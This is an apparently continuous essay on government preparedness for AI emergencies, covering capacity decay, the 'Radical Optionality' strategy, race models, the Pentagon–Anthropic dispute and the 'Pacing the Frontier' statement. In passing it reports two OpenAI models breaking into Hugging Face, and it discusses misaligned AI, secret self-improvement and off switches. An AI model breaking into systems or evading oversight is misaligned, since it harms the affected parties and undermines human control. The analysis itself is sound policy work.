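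Later research suggests voters may be less short-sighted than this. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a national survey experiment in which the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study, which attributes opposition to a lack of information about the benefits. These findings are compatible with the election results, because people may support preparedness in a survey and still not notice it when they vote. Healy and Malhotra also found that relief spending won votes only when it was paid to individuals, and that spending on debris removal won none. A standby office for AI makes no such payments, so politicians can expect to gain few votes by funding it and lose few by closing it.

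### Decay in AI policy so far

The US government has recently lost many of the people it would need in an AI emergency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, shrank from about 3,400 employees in January 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of the year, a decay rate of 0.35 in headcount alone. The first head of the institute that became CAISI left in February 2025, more than a year before the White House removed Collin Burns. In March 2025 the government closed 18F, its in-house technology consultancy. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) is an opinion piece from October, but the staffing figures support its call to rebuild the government's expertise immediately.

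One year of mass departures is a poor guide to the next five, and most of the people who left the cybersecurity agency did not test AI models. But ordinary turnover also reduces capacity, even if the government keeps the budget intact and replaces everyone who leaves. Suppose testers leave at a rate of 0.25 a year, each vacancy takes six months to fill because of security clearances, and newcomers need a year before they can lead a test. Then 89% of posts are filled at any time, and 78% of the people in them are experienced. So only 69% of posts have someone who could lead a test in an emergency, which is about the 70% assumed for *k* in the standby office example.

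Rules about AI can age even faster. *Radical Optionality* gives an older example, a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations costing over $100 million at cloud prices. Less than four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of the underlying model cost $5.6 million, about one-eighteenth of the bill's cost threshold. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, but on a natural reading the bill's threshold did too.

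The $100 million test would probably still have covered the largest American models, but it would have missed cheaper models of similar ability, and more of them over time. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the computing threshold, but the bill adjusted the dollar threshold only for inflation, so it would have risen each year while the cost of training a model of a given ability fell. When California passed a different AI law, SB 53, in 2025, it dropped the training-cost test and used computing power and company revenue instead.

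### Slowing the decay

Everyday use is probably the best protection against decay, because it keeps people in practice and produces something useful in quiet years. California now requires hospitals to hold a three-month supply of masks and gowns. A hospital can use its oldest masks first and replace them as it goes, so few should expire. AI testers who examine every major new model also stay up to date. But the everyday work has to resemble the emergency. Making small batches did not prepare the vaccine factories for mass production, and routine testing wouldn't teach an office how to withdraw a model overnight from thousands of hospitals and banks.

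Drills can cover the tasks that ordinary work leaves out. Suppose readiness decays at a rate of 0.25, and each drill reveals what has gone wrong so that someone can fix it. Average readiness between drills *T* years apart is then

(1 − e^(−δ*T*))/(δ*T*).

The chance that the capacity works when needed is 57% with a drill every five years, 88% with one every year and 94% with one every six months, so a yearly drill provides most of the benefit. That benefit depends on someone having the time and money to make repairs. In August 2019, a US exercise called Crimson Contagion showed that the country would run short of protective equipment in a flu pandemic and would struggle to buy more abroad. The report came out in January 2020, the month Covid-19 reached the United States.

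Multi-year funding protects a programme from a single bad budget. If each vote carries a 10% chance of cancellation, a programme has a 35% chance of surviving ten yearly votes and an 81% chance of surviving two five-yearly votes. Congress tried this in 2004 with Project BioShield, setting aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against terrorist attacks. It later moved some of the money to other uses, so the protection was partial. The fund also covered only the purchase of the products, and the cost of replacing them fell on the stockpile's annual budget. A fund for AI preparedness should include upkeep from the start, even if that means buying less.

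An expiry date can force legislators to update a rule, but it can also cause the rule to lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks, expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it about six weeks later, at first only until the end of January. A standby AI law could avoid this by putting the expiry date on its numerical thresholds and making the power itself permanent. If the regulator missed the deadline, the old thresholds would stay in force and part of its leadership's budget would be frozen until it published new ones. Some such penalty seems necessary, since the stockpile's managers failed to carry out the legally required review of its contents three years in a row.

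An office short of money should stop maintaining tests that new models always pass, such as Zero Energy, and use its budget to keep the people who can build harder ones.

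## The argument for preparing now, premise by premise

Paying to maintain standby capacity makes sense only if the capacity was worth building. *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026 by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, makes the boldest case for building it. The paper advises governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and devote an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital to being able to regulate well later. The scale of that commitment is what makes the strategy "radical".

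They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what dangers they will bring or how best to govern them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
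- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Their policy list is mostly about information and people. Companies would report on their models to a federal agency and publish their safety plans, and auditors would later check the plans and whether companies follow them. Employees could warn the government of serious dangers without losing their jobs. Governments would test models, share results with allies, hire more experts than they currently need, and set security standards to stop the theft of model weights. Regulators would decide which models the rules cover, so that definitions could change quickly. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had a federal policy to replace them.

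The strategy also depends on conditions outside the four assumptions. The uncertainty has to shrink while there is still time to act, and the costs have to be small compared with the benefits. Officials have to avoid misusing the capacity, and leaders have to use it when they should.

### Transformative AI within ten years

Winter and Bullock don't defend this assumption, but even fairly slow forecasts support it. The LEAP experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance that their demanding version of AGI will exist by 2039 (80% × one quarter), and the AI Futures Project would put the chance much higher. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) asks readers to accept only a small chance within about 15 years.

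The timing of transformative AI matters as well as its total probability. Suppose someone gives it a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, including a 10% chance in the first three. If a testing body takes three years to build, only the remaining 20 percentage points count in favour of building it.

The June order against Anthropic supports the assumption that some oversight is inevitable, since the order came from an administration that had just disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

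### Whether rivals will wait for the answers

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if nothing terrible happens in the meantime, but in a race a rival may deploy first. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy AGI. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and *D* the loss to each country if it is not. The country that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are

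leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. Each country prefers to deploy first whenever *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. Between these thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", countries race even though they expect to lose by it.

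The table uses invented numbers, with *I* at 1, π at 80% and nothing for the follower.

| Loss to each country (*D*) | Countries race if *V* is above | Worthwhile for the leader if *V* is above | Worthwhile for both together if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to hold back. In Tan's model, by contrast, holding back doesn't protect anyone from the other side's mistake.

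This gets worse if a country believes it is the more careful developer. If *D* is 20 and the country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's only 70%, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 2. This exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the country would rather deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing. A "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone the danger is real, would raise *D* and strengthen this motive.

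If Tan is right, better evidence of danger won't by itself slow a race, and a strategy of waiting for that evidence has a serious problem. But he compares only leading and following. He leaves out the possibility that both countries wait, which would help them both because π rises with time spent on safety research. He also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can last if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing, since their players choose before the race begins and his are already racing.

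The problem is less severe within one country, because a government can bind all its companies at once. Between countries, verification would help while both are far from AGI, since each could see that it had time to be careful. Once AGI is close, verification could backfire, because a country that sees it is about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine verification with an agreement to share the gains. With *D* at 20 in the example, the follower would need to get about 44% of the value for countries to race no sooner than is good for both together. The United States and China seem unlikely to agree to that soon. Winter and Bullock recommend sharing information with allies but list no tools for checking what rivals are doing.

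### How much of the capacity is slow to build

Skilled staff and secure testing have long lead times, as earlier examples showed, but some items on the list are much quicker. Under the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department one email every few months. The slow part of such a rule is getting it through Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, or training people to interpret the emails.

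The June order against Anthropic also shows that a government may be able to improvise the legal power to act but not the judgement. This supports one of Winter and Bullock's better points, that an unprepared government may well act anyway, harshly or incompetently. Private regulation wouldn't remove the need for government expertise either. Winter and Bullock note that two leading proposals for it, by Dean Ball and by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, both rely on a competent government office to oversee the private bodies.

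### The 95% argument

Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would justify its cost "a thousand times over". For a $1 billion programme, that means an expected benefit of $1 trillion, so success would have to be worth $20 trillion.

The programme would break even with much less than that, if success were worth only $20 billion. If a good transition to transformative AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, a successful programme has to raise the chance of a good transition by only 0.02 percentage points. If there is just a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives at all, the required increase is 0.1 points. That is a low threshold, but a 5% chance of "some positive impact" doesn't guarantee that a programme will reach it, and later testers surely add less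 than earlier ones.

The argument also assumes that in the other 95% of cases, the only loss is money. Suppose a measure has a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal harm, perhaps by collecting companies' secrets in one place where foreign spies can steal them. Its expected benefit is zero even before subtracting its cost. Higher stakes increase the potential harm as much as the potential benefit. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures and limit their claim to those likely to do more good than harm, but that is often the hardest thing to know about an untried measure.

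Programmes also compete with each other. If one has a 5% chance of success and another has a 20% chance of achieving the same thing at the same price, a government that funds the first instead of the second gives up three-quarters of the expected benefit. A rich government could borrow enough money to fund both, but experienced testers and time in Congress would still be scarce, so "almost unlimited" makes more sense for money than for political capital. The 95% argument can show that a programme is better than nothing, but not that it is the best use of the people who would run it.

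### Investment that waits for the rules

Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear the costs of their strategy and the effect on innovation to be negligible. But companies may put off investments until they know what rules a better-equipped government will make. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, models a firm that knows its tax rate is about to change but doesn't know how. The firm delays projects and accumulates cash, then invests heavily once it learns the new rate. In her numerical example, the 25% rate has a 55% chance of falling to 15% in six months; otherwise, it will rise to 35%. The firm stops investing for the whole six months, even though a tax cut is more likely than an increase. She suggests that the same reasoning applies to financial regulation and energy policy.

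Suppose companies plan to invest $500 billion in AI data centres in a year, and uncertainty about new rules makes them postpone 2% of it by six months. If the postponed investment would have earned 10% a year, the delay costs about $0.5 billion. That cost wouldn't appear in any budget, but it equals a quarter of the standby office's premium for ten years.

The effect is probably weaker for frontier AI than for most industries. In Stokey's model, a firm can wait because nobody else can take its project, and she notes that open competition to be first would rule out delay. Developers racing to train the next model therefore have little reason to wait, though a company with its own building site and power supply might. The delay is also shorter when uncertainty is lower, and it starts later when the policy change is far off. So a dormant power that officials might use once in 30 years should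 deter less investment than a bill that could pass next spring.

Legislators who stall can cause the same delay, which is a problem for the advice that Congress not override state laws yet. Waiting keeps Congress's options open but leaves companies unsure for longer about which rules will apply.

### Whether officials would misuse the capacity

A familiar objection is that a regulator with new capacity will use it even where it isn't needed. Winter and Bullock admit they can't rule this out, but they think keeping regulators weak would be short-sighted. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators. Bullock adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be glad to have a government that can regulate competently.

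They also consider whether flexible rules weaken democracy, since an agency that skips public consultation can act faster but hears from fewer people. They reply that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something far less democratic, such as a secret state project to build AI. That is plausible, but the concern remains, and it is a reason to limit what agencies may decide alone.

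The objection they take most seriously is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself and punish its enemies. They therefore left wider emergency powers off their list, such as an expanded version of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. An AI emergency might require the executive to act fast, but a government can also turn such powers against its critics. Testing and similar capacities help a government protect people while adding much less to its power to threaten them.

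Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

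The court pointed out that using the Act would have implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied it was a threat. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The label followed, and Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received one before.

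In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel label under a different law, from 2018. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical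 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the same two judges suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the vendor could be enough to justify the label, which is a justification an administration could give for labeling any AI company it disliked.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the Pentagon faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the California court agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor reason to ban defence contractors from all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth did in February.

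The appeals court refused in April to suspend the label under the 2018 law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the label has been in force since March. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

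As with the June order, the administration used an existing power for a new purpose. The dispute also weakens Winter and Bullock's answer to the hammer objection, because they count the White House among the supervisors and here the president gave the order himself. Their suggestion elsewhere that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders wouldn't have prevented this dispute, which was about uses the Pentagon considered lawful.

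Their policy list holds up better. Nothing on it would have made the label easier to impose, and an independent testing body might have made it harder by giving the courts more to examine than a four-page memo. The drafting of such laws still matters, because the Biden administration based its mild reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, the same law that Hegseth threatened to use. A new law that authorised only reporting would be safer.

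Misuse can quickly outweigh the benefits of a coercive power. If the chance of needless use in the standby office example rises from 2% to 10%, the office's expected loss grows from $0.1 billion to $3.7 billion. A testing office that can't issue orders has much less power to misuse.

### Whether leaders would use it

Winter and Bullock say little about whether leaders would act, although governments have often left prepared powers unused. One item on their list, rules that take effect automatically when a specified trigger occurs, would help. Testing and reporting mostly avoid the problem because officials use them all the time.

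### What survives if a premise fails

Radical optionality advises governments to build capacity now and to hold off on heavy rules, and these two recommendations depend on different premises. The case for building capacity now depends mainly on how long it takes to build, because a government that could assemble a good testing body in a month could safely wait even if transformative AI were certain. The case for holding off on heavy rules depends on governments learning what they need to know in time to act. Someone persuaded by Tan's model should doubt the advice to hold off, but has at least as much reason to build the capacity.

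| If it turns out that | Still worth having | Hard to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI is not coming | Whistleblower protection, a small testing team | A large reserve of experts |
| Rivals will not wait | Verification tools, laboratory security | Putting off rules until the evidence is better |
| Capacity is quick to build | Reporting rules | Hiring far ahead of need |
| Money or experts are scarce | Reporting rules, whistleblower protection | "Almost unlimited" spending |
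| Officials misuse their powers | Independent testing, whistleblower protection | Broad emergency powers |
| Leaders will not act | Laboratory security, published test results | Dormant shutdown powers |

The case for a dormant shutdown power depends on most of the premises being true. If it needs five, and each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. That could still be enough to justify a cheap, well-guarded power that might prevent a catastrophe, but not unlimited spending.

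The case for whistleblower protection requires assuming much less, because the protection costs little and gives officials no power over a company that doesn't retaliate against whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. The bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Winter and Bullock support, would cover people who tell a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

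## Where sceptics and the worried agree on preparing, and where they part

Whistleblower protection can win support from people with very different forecasts because it requires so few assumptions. Other preparations can too, if they are cheap enough. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI emergency in the next ten years at 5% and a worried colleague puts it at 60%. With the numbers from the standby office example, acting now makes sense only above 38%, so only the colleague would favour it. But the improved version of the office, which leaders would use in 80% of emergencies and which would work 95% of the time, is worth funding above 4.9%. Both should vote to fund it, and they don't have to agree about what AI will do.

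Sceptics and the worried may still argue later about whether to use the office. Funding it only postpones that dispute, which helps if better evidence arrives in the meantime.

### Resilience and the off switch

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are the best-known critics of the idea that superintelligence is close. They don't call themselves sceptics. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They think this will hold even if capabilities advance quickly, because people first have to build products, reorganise their work and change laws.

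In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they ask governments to focus on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Many of the measures they suggest are "no regret" policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for the free press. They also favour open models and competition between regulators, but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They think governments should pursue both cautiously and be ready to change course.

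They oppose attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI (nonproliferation). The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and a defence that depends on a few companies can fail if someone steals one model. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimates that restrictions could keep dangerous capabilities from the public for a few months at most.

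Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the arithmetic in the example above. They think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, since there are no comparable past events to count and no precise models. They support preparation without relying on such estimates, because they want policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

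The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects human extinction if companies continue on their present course. Its *Summary* of the paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects and check that nobody is running one in secret. MIRI wants work on the switch to begin now because it could take years. It argues that the work doesn't require global agreement on a halt, since it "seems uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology.

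MIRI openly argues that a long halt to frontier development should come next, although narrow AI for medicine could continue. Enforcing the halt would involve restricting advanced chips, limiting the publication of better training methods and steering key researchers towards safer work. The off switch is much more controversial once these measures are listed, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear government control over what researchers may publish and where they may go.

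### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025, Kapoor and people from the opposing camp spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published a joint list with authors of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of extremely fast progress. By "strong AGI" they mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agree that:

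1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future.
3. AI will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks soon.
4. AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
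7. Today's AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
8. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits and stronger whistleblower protection.
9. Governments must build the capacity to track and understand AI.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

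The first five points are forecasts, and some have held up poorly. The article predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By August 2026 OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics (Mowshowitz 2026, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so it might no longer endorse the fourth point.

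The policy points have lasted better because none of them depends on a date. They also don't require the two camps to settle their main dispute. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and soon make the other side's calculations irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles in the outside world would still slow it down. Both sides can want governments to watch for secret self-improvement, because the AI Futures Project expects to see it and Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know if they were wrong.

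The list doesn't include pausing development, restricting who may build AI, or giving officials the power to withdraw a model. The two camps agree that governments should be able to see what is happening, but they don't agree on whether governments should be able to stop it.

### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* goes further and asks the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would give the world the option to slow down later, and the statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

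More than 1,200 employees of rival companies signed the statement within about two days. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. These are small minorities, but the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording. The statement therefore partly reflects company positions as well as the views of staff.

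The statement doesn't specify the tools, who would decide to use them or what evidence would justify doing so. The signatories' comments show that their aims differ widely. Dawn Song of Meta calls deliberate pacing a potentially extreme measure that "we may never need". Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive, and his colleague Micah Carroll wants to be able to impose an indefinite ban at short notice. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, envisages a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate", as Mowshowitz quotes him. Carroll and Ball want the same tools but might use them to set very different rates of progress.

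Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the statement existed but accused it of "softpedaling". He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz prefers that version but thinks many people would not have signed it if it had included the word "stop". Other critics suspected that the companies wanted rules to keep out competitors or were advertising how powerful their products are. O'Callahan, a signatory at Google, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He is probably right about them, but a sincere proposal can still favour large companies.

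### Did the wording win the support?

Mowshowitz gives much of the credit to the word "pace" and to asking for preparation instead of action. An open letter from March 2023 offers some support for this. It asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months and collected more than 30,000 signatures, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Amodei did sign the milder 2026 text. By then, however, models were far more capable, and two of OpenAI's had just broken into Hugging Face, so the wording may explain only a little of the change.

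A survey experiment could separate these causes by asking some people, chosen at random, to support a slowdown and others to support developing the means for one. About 1,600 people per version would be enough to reliably detect a five-point difference. Mowshowitz cites no such experiment, and the case for the preparedness framing in AI so far rests on opinion and comparisons like the one above. The earlier finding that Americans are as interested in disaster preparedness as in relief compares preparing with helping victims afterwards, not with restricting an industry now, so it doesn't settle the question.

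### Different capacities under one name

"Preparedness" can mean backup computers for a hospital or a power to shut down the AI model the hospital uses, so people who agree on the word may want to fund very different things.

| Capacity | Narayanan and Kapoor | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to monitor frontier AI | Helpful in any future | Needed for the off switch |
| Better cyber and biological defences | The main defence against misuse | Probably too weak against misuse, and no protection against losing control of AI |
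| Monitoring of data centres to enforce limits | Less practical as training gets cheaper | Essential |
| Power to stop development or releases | Needs an unusually strong justification | Essential, and probably soon used |
| Wide release of open models | Worth promoting cautiously | Dangerous |

The two sides clearly agree only on the first row. Even there, Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on how criminals actually use AI, while MIRI wants to detect forbidden projects, so the two would hire different people.

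The rest of the table matters because money and legislators' time are limited. Narayanan and Kapoor would spend them on AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Howell (2026) similarly argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models. These measures would be worth having, but if a legislator spent the whole preparedness budget on them, the government would be no better able to stop a dangerous training run.

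Rinehart argues for waiting, but he shares some common ground with the worried. He thinks detection matters more than prevention for the gravest risks, and detection also requires testers.

### Why either side might withdraw

Sceptics may see a power prepared in advance as the start of permanent control. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, it burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the US government's attempts in the 1990s to control encryption, which court rulings and executive action eventually reversed. They want anyone proposing restrictions on AI to say where those restrictions would end, because otherwise each new model could become a reason for more restrictions.

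If there is a 2% chance that leaders will use the improved standby office needlessly, it breaks even when the chance of an emergency is 4.9%. If the chance of needless use is 10%, the break-even point rises to 10.6%, and the sceptic who puts the chance of an emergency at 5% should vote against it. That sceptic could accept every technical claim the worried colleague makes and still refuse because of the risk that officials will use the office needlessly.

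Events since July give the fear some support. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause development at once, and cited the statement, which he described as a call for "a pause button". In September Amodei urged the industry to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another signatory, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). They had reasons to become more worried, and none of this shows that the July request was a trick. But a sceptic who had agreed only to prepare would have seen prominent allies call for a slowdown within two months.

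People also disagree about who should control the pace of AI development. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that suspending antitrust law so that companies can coordinate a slowdown would create a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but doesn't think the industry should set its own pace, least of all when Amodei's company is ahead.

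Those who expect fast progress have the opposite worry, that preparing will become an excuse not to act. For the colleague who puts the chance of an emergency at 60%, acting now is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 50, or $28 billion. The original standby office, which leaders would use only half the time and which might have decayed, is worth $14.4 billion. The colleague should oppose that office if voting for it lets legislators put off action they would otherwise take. The improved office is worth about $34 billion, more than acting now, so the objection no longer holds if leaders really would use the office.

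Some people think preparing is no longer enough. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued in August that the situation was so dangerous that it would be rational for a single laboratory to stop capabilities research even if nobody else did. Stronger coordination tools would still help, but he wouldn't wait for them.

### Comparing the words with votes and money

Support for preparing has produced little federal legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2026 that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps want, such as transparency and auditing. They blame the difficulty of passing ordinary laws, which leads the government to use executive orders instead. The June order against Anthropic fits that explanation. In mid-September, Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) still described Congress as divided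 and inactive.

President Trump has shown no enthusiasm for slowing AI development. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that, when asked in September about Amodei's call to slow down, he allowed that the government could put up guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". He was not responding to the July request for tools, so his remarks don't show that he would refuse to fund them. But the Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026) reports that he also called himself the only guardrail AI needed, which is hard to reconcile with building institutions to provide guardrails.

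Individual legislators have gone further than the two camps' joint list. The AI Kill Switch Act has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor but was still in committee in late August. Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*, endorsed the employees' request and also called for mandatory rules, which the request doesn't mention. The lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

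Budgets are a better test of support than endorsements, and Britain is funding government testing much better than the United States is. It has promised AISI another £120 million, while CAISI receives $10 million a year. Government testing has broader support across the two camps than any other capacity, so a US government that wanted to prepare could start there without first deciding which camp is right about AI.

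Narayanan and Kapoor expect even the easy measures to be hard to achieve, and see little hope for more radical ones if the easy ones fail. Legislators could make the easy measures more likely to pass by putting testing, reporting and whistleblower protection in one bill and shutdown powers in another. Sceptics could then vote for the first bill without fearing that they were also creating shutdown powers, and the worried could support it without accepting it as a substitute for action.
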